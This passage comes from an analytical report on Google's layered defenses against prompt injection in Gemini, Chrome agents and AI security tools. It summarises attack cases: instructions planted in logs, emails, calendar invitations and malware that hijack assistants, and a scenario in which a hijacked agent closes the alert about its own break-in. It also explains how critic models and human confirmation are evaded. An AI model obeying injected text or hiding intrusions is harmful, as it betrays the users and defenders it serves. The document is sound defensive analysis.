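Google does not appear to have announced any product that runs CaMeL in full. The products it has described combine some fixed rules with several defenses that depend on language models or other trained classifiers.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists five defenses that supplement Gemini's training. Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files and remove what they find. Reminders placed around the retrieved content tell Gemini to keep to the user's task. The software also removes suspicious links and refuses to display images from external addresses, because an image's address can contain stolen data, which reaches the attacker's server as soon as the program tries to load the image. For risky operations, such as deleting calendar events, Gemini may ask the user to confirm. Google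 also notifies users when it has stopped an attack.

Rewording an attack can defeat the classifiers and reminders but not the image rule, which applies regardless of what the model has read. However, the image rule blocks only one route of attack.

Chrome's defenses come closest to CaMeL. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a "User Alignment Critic" partly inspired by CaMeL. The critic is a second Gemini-based model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. It sees a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly.

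Chrome's planning model reads the page and a critic checks the actions it proposes, whereas CaMeL keeps the attacker's text away from the planner. Chrome's design lets the agent respond to what it finds on a website, which CaMeL does badly, but it gives up CaMeL's guarantee. Parker calls the planning model "inherently vulnerable" to injection. A hijacked planner chooses the actions that the critic sees, and it could propose one that looks reasonable. For example, if a fake review persuades a shopping agent to pick the wrong T-shirt, adding that shirt to the cart still matches the user's goal.

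Chrome also limits the websites an agent can use during a task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may click and type. A component that doesn't see web content decides which sites go on each list. Google first released a simpler version with only the second list. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens banking or medical sites, and the agent tries to pause before making purchases or sending messages. Google pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches of these boundaries.

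Gavish describes a continuing routine for defending Google's office software. His team collects new attacks, generates variants, retrains its classifiers and Gemini on them, and measures the effect by attacking the products with and without each change. He reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but gives no figures. A central policy engine controls the fixed rules, including which tools an agent may use in sequence. Engineers can change these rules, for example to block a particular pattern of text, faster than they can retrain a model. David C warns against relying on such blocklists because attackers can rephrase, but they make sense as a stopgap while engineers retrain a model.

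Google Cloud offers a similar mixture to businesses that build their own agents. Its *Govern your agents* describes a gateway that by default blocks every connection an administrator hasn't approved. Administrators can also write rules in plain language about how an agent may use its tools. An engine checks each proposed action against these rules and the user's intent. The engine grew out of academic work called Contextual Agent Security, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. The rules are easier to write than CaMeL's policies, which are code. But Google Cloud advises administrators to phrase them carefully because a language model interprets them, which also makes enforcement less predictable than with CaMeL's interpreter.

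### Willison's objection to defenses that usually work

Willison admired CaMeL because it doesn't try to fix AI's failings with more AI. He called it the first credible mitigation he had seen that relied on established security engineering, and the first to claim strong guarantees. He faults most other defenses because in application security "99% is a failing grade", since an attacker will look for the 1% of attacks that get through. He hopes for a version with good default policies, because he doubts ordinary users can manage their own.

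Willison applied the same standard to Google's approach to agents, which combines fixed rules with an AI-based layer. He liked the fixed rules, such as one that blocks any purchase above $500 and asks the user about those between $100 and $500. He had trouble seeing what the AI-based layer added if it couldn't guarantee anything. Google's engineers concede that this layer "cannot provide absolute guarantees" and is not enough on its own for critical or irreversible actions. They keep it because fixed rules are poor at judging context and new threats. In an earlier exchange, Willison had quoted Google's security team as expecting no "silver bullet" and favoring a combination of defenses.

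Combining layers helps more when they fail independently. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks independently, together they miss 1%. If they miss the same attacks, together they still miss 10%, and an adaptive attacker looks for wording that fools both. Chrome's critic is more promising than a second filter that reads the same page, because the critic doesn't see the attacker's text.

Some outside evidence suggests that Google's layers reduce the danger. Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed that a malicious email or calendar invitation could hijack Gemini assistants and, for instance, switch on appliances in the user's home. They rated 73% of the threats they analyzed as high or critical. After Google added protections, they judged that the risk could fall to between very low and medium. These are expert ratings, not measured success rates, so they don't show how often a determined attacker would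 still get through.

Willison's standard is right for actions that nobody can undo, because a single missed attack can do permanent harm. It is too strict for misleading summaries, which a filter sometimes catches even though CaMeL's rules can't. Google engineers Shubham Saboo and Eric Dong now argue for a division much like the one he wants. In Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*, they recommend leaving the reasoning to the model while the surrounding infrastructure "enforces strict limits".

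## Whether prompt injection cancels the gain in Google's security tools

Google does not appear to have published anything that weighs its 2024 claim about defenders against its later research on prompt injection. The 2024 report came closest by warning that insecure security tools would give attackers a way in, but Google wrote it before measuring how easily attackers could hijack Gemini. Later publications tend to give both messages without connecting them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) advises organizations, in the same sentence, to test their systems with prompt injection and to begin using AI-powered defense as a "force multiplier", but it doesn't discuss what happens when attackers use prompt injection against that defense.

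Readers therefore have to piece together Google's reconciliation of the two positions from several documents. Its view is roughly that defenders gain from AI if they build the tools securely, that prompt injection has to be managed because nobody can eliminate it, and that an agent needs limited powers, a human in control and a record of what it did. Google Cloud makes the first point when it writes that AI can become a force multiplier "when implemented securely".

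### What Google asks of an agent

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025), the paper that Willison reviewed, gives the fullest account of that condition. It starts from the trade-off that greater autonomy makes an agent both more useful and more dangerous. Its three principles are that an agent must have human controllers, its powers must have limits, and people must be able to observe its plans and actions.

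Human control means that the system can distinguish its controllers' instructions from everything else the agent reads, and that a person must explicitly confirm any critical or irreversible action, such as changing security settings. The limits on the agent's power should change with the task, so that an agent helping with creative writing can't delete files. Observation requires logs of what the agent read, which tools it called, what it produced and, ideally, its intermediate reasoning.

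Adam Shostack, a threat modeling specialist, teased Google on his blog, Shostack + Friends, for announcing that agents' powers must be limited. Limits that change with the task are less obvious, though, and Willison called them a more sophisticated approach to agent permissions than he had seen. Human control is harder to achieve when models confuse instructions with data. Díaz and Olive call the framework "aspirational" in their abstract.

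Mandiant's warnings have since become more pointed. In *AI risk and resilience* (2026), published in September, Mandiant writes that a single poisoned data source can turn a trusted agent into a channel for exploring a company's network and moving through it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* that Mandiant's testers still find prompt injection among the main ways to attack companies' AI systems, alongside ordinary faults such as badly set file permissions. Google Cloud has also attributed the most pressing problems more to basic flaws than to new attacks against AI. Giving an agent too many permissions is one such flaw, and it makes an injection much more damaging.

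Chris Betz, who thought in 2024 that it was too early to say which side AI would help, now makes Google Cloud's case as its CISO. In Poireault's *Google Cloud's New CISO Chris Betz on Integrating AI in Cyber Defenses* (2026), he ranks the security expert as the most important part of a good AI defense, followed by the harness (the software around the model) and then the model itself. He would take a weaker model with a good harness and a good expert over the best model without them.

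Betz was more specific in November, saying in *Google Cloud CISO talks agentic AI security* (Zorz, 2026) that a person should be able to understand any automated defensive decision in 60 seconds and reverse it in 30. These are design goals, not measurements. At 60 seconds each, an analyst working without a break could check at most 480 decisions in an eight-hour shift. Reversal also helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. An analyst can restore an account that an agent wrongly disabled but can't undo a data theft. A hijacked model's explanation may also sound reasonable, so the analyst needs evidence that the model can't alter.

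### Three kinds of security tool

How much damage an injection can do depends mainly on whether the tool reads text an attacker wrote, whether anyone can check its output, and whether it can act alone. Google does not appear to have compared its tools this way, so the comparison below is independent analysis.

| Tool | Reads an attacker's text? | How to check the output | Acts alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
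| Bug finder | Sometimes | Run the test case | No |
| Assistant that summarizes alerts | Routinely | Reread the original records | No |
| Agent that closes alerts or changes access | Routinely | Review its actions afterward | Yes |

A bug finder such as Big Sleep reads source code, and outsiders can contribute code and comments to an open-source project. If a planted comment led the model to treat a dangerous function as safe, the tool would miss the flaw. The developers would then be about as well off as before they ran it, provided they had kept their other tests. Making the tool report a false crash would be much harder, because the program has to fail when somebody runs the test case. This check can confirm a reported flaw, but the absence of a crash doesn't prove that the code is safe.

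A miss does more harm when a team relies on a scanner to decide which software packages are safe to install, because the malware then gets in. A repair agent such as CodeMender could also write a patch that contains a new flaw, which is a good reason to keep requiring the developer's approval.

CaMeL's fixed plan is a poor fit for bug hunting, where each step depends on the code the agent has just read. Isolation like Chrome's can provide much of the same protection, because it leaves a hijacked agent with little to steal and no easy way to send data out.

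An assistant that summarizes alerts can't avoid hostile text, because attackers write the phishing emails and can influence what a company's systems record in their logs. A successful injection could make the assistant describe a break-in as routine maintenance or leave it out of the summary. An analyst can compare the summary with the original records, but doing so every time would use up the time the assistant saved.

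CaMeL would suit this work fairly well because the plan can be the same whatever the alerts contain: fetch last night's alerts, summarize them, and show the result. CaMeL would protect the data but not prevent a false summary, which is the main danger here. Summarizing each alert in a separate model call would help, since injected text in one alert couldn't then hide the others. An attacker could still disguise the alert that contains the injected text, so ordinary software should display each alert's severity next to its summary.

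An agent that closes alerts or changes access reads the same hostile text and acts before anyone has checked its conclusion. An attacker who fooled it might get it to close the alert about the attacker's own break-in, grant access to a stolen account or lock out the staff responding to the attack. The closed alert may be the hardest of these to fix because nobody sees it. Betz told Zorz that the alert of the future will be the "verified conclusion of an automated investigation". If a hijacked investigation concludes that nothing happened, the analyst gets no alert to understand in 60 seconds or reverse in 30.

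CaMeL is a poor fit for this agent, which needs protection the most. The right response depends on what the investigation finds, and CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks in AgentDojo. Developers could write the possible responses into the plan as branches, but injected text can still influence which branch runs, so the agent is only as safe as its most harmful branch. If the agent is allowed to isolate a laptop or call an analyst, but never to close a serious alert or widen anyone's access, a successful injection can cause disruption or delay but can't give the attacker new permissions.

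Díaz and colleagues want a person to confirm changes to security settings, which would rule out the most dangerous version of this agent. They also describe rules that depend on whether an agent has recently read untrusted data. Because a security agent nearly always has, such a rule would either interrupt it constantly or need an exception for a tool that attackers especially want to fool.

On this analysis, prompt injection takes away little of the gain from bug finders and some of the gain from summaries. It could outweigh the gain from an agent that acts on what it reads without human review, because the attacker may gain the agent's powers.

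### Injection cases in security products

The clearest case in a Google product involves Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains logs to Google Cloud customers. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how an outsider could insert instructions in a customer's log. When the customer asked about recent activity, the assistant might follow those instructions and show a phishing link. Tenable, a security company, thought an attacker might also be able to misuse systems connected to Gemini. It rated the risk as medium.

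Tenable reported the problem in December 2024, and 11 weeks later Google said it had resolved it. Log summaries no longer contain clickable links. Like Google's rule against external images, this is a fixed limit, but a summary could still contain false information. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection*, which covers this flaw and two others, experts urge network defenders to treat AI integrations as "active threat surfaces".

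Tenable reported a demonstration and named no victims. In another demonstration, Mandiant's testers got a company's internal assistant to copy confidential code to an outside account. Pogorelec reports that the assistant used only permissions it legitimately had and that the account was on an approved website. A list of approved sites was therefore too broad a limit to prevent the copying.

Google Cloud reports that Google's testers have also hidden malicious code in chat transcripts and used it to attack servers successfully. It warns that displaying or summarizing such a transcript can be enough to trigger the attack. This complicates the advice to record everything an agent does, because the records may contain an attacker's text and another AI tool may later read them.

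Malware authors have started adding text meant to mislead AI tools that analyze their code. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a sample containing an instruction for AI models to report no malware. The instruction failed against both OpenAI models that the researchers tried, and the sample looked like an unfinished prototype. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) relays an account of spyware with text apparently meant to disrupt AI scanners. This might work on a poorly designed tool that relies on a language model for its first judgment, but conventional detection methods still work.

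The most serious evidence comes from actual break-ins. In March 2026, Mandiant responded to incidents linked to a group it calls UNC6780, which used prompt injection to manipulate AI coding assistants and security scanners. The group used more than half a dozen methods against AI tools and open-source software, and Mandiant does not say how much of the damage injection caused.

In another of Mandiant's cases, an attacker hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant, and the assistant recommended a software package that the attacker had poisoned. Malware then spread to about 100 code repositories and stole the company's source code. The assistant wasn't a security tool. Mandiant attributes this to the hijacked session and the poisoned package, not to hidden instructions.

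None of these accounts identifies a victim who lost data because hidden text fooled a security tool. Such losses may be rare, but they would also be hard to discover, since the attack may be meant to keep an alert from reaching anyone.

### Whether attackers gain faster

A tool with a known weakness may still be worth using if attackers would otherwise gain too large an advantage. Google's reports on attackers became steadily more urgent during 2026.

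In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The exploit let someone with a valid password bypass the second login check in a popular administration tool. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which included an invented severity score, and does not believe the model was Gemini. Criminals planned to use the exploit against many targets, but Google's discovery may have prevented that. The flaw was a logic error, a kind that language models are good at spotting and fuzzers tend to miss, so defenders' bug-finding tools should benefit from the same ability.

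By September, Google was describing attacks that agents largely carried out. One criminal used a system of several agents to build and launch a large credential theft in less than six hours, according to CyberInsider. In November, Google declared that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". That declaration slightly overstates the evidence, because in the stage that Google says attackers have reached, AI models carry out several phases of an attack with at least one human operator involved (Mancini, 2026, *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*).

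John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, concluded that defenders must "embrace agentic defense" or risk falling behind. Google Cloud also wants security staff to become coordinators instead of manual investigators. Google has a commercial interest in this advice. *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) promotes the company's AI Threat Defense product alongside the November findings.

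The reports are good evidence that attackers have become faster, but much weaker evidence that attackers gain more from AI than defenders do, because nobody has a comparable count of the attacks that AI helped prevent.

Hultquist also said that these attacks exploit unfixed problems with greater speed and scale, and don't depend on groundbreaking methods. Mandiant likewise reports that, for the sixth year in a row, attackers most often got into victims' systems by exploiting software flaws. If most attacks begin this way, finding and fixing flaws is the most urgent work to automate, and it is also where prompt injection harms defenders least.

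When an intruder is already inside a network, defenders may have only minutes to respond. Even then, a language model doesn't have to decide what to do. Ordinary software can isolate a machine when a fixed rule applies, and persuasive text in a log has no effect on that software. But fixed rules can do only some of what an agent would do.

### The pressure to give agents more power

Critics can build much of their case from Google's own statements. Díaz and colleagues rely on a person to confirm critical actions, while Betz told Zorz that, against agentic hacking, "human reaction time is no longer a viable baseline". A company that accepts Betz's view will be tempted to remove that person, who is the most important safeguard when an injection succeeds. It may do so before anyone has found a reliable way to contain injection. An attacker who could previously only mislead an analyst might then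 change the company's defenses.

Check Point Research raised this concern in 2025, asking how far to trust a model that reads hostile input, makes the final decision on whether a file is malicious and may be allowed to run commands. Advice from David C of the National Cyber Security Centre would rule out such a model wherever the remaining risk is intolerable.

Google replies that defenders should extend autonomy in stages. Betz speaks of "graduated autonomy" between specialized agents and a central coordinator, and wants security teams to attack these systems continually to see how they behave before deployment. His main concern is being able to trace, audit and reverse every action an agent takes. Google Cloud adds that a human should always be in charge, and that developers should divide a job among several agents if it becomes too complex for a person to oversee. Delay is also risky,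 because an automated attack can spread through a network while an analyst is still reading the first alert.

This is a good answer for actions that are easy to see and undo, such as isolating a laptop. It is less convincing for closing alerts, where a mistake stays hidden, and for granting access, since an intruder may need it for only a few minutes. Dividing the work among agents also creates new routes for injected text, as the experiment with three CaMeL agents showed.

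Graduated autonomy also needs a standard for deciding when an agent is ready for more power, and Google does not appear to have published one. A sensible minimum would be to repeat the 2025 Gemini experiment on the security agent, with its real tools and an attack that adapts to its defenses.
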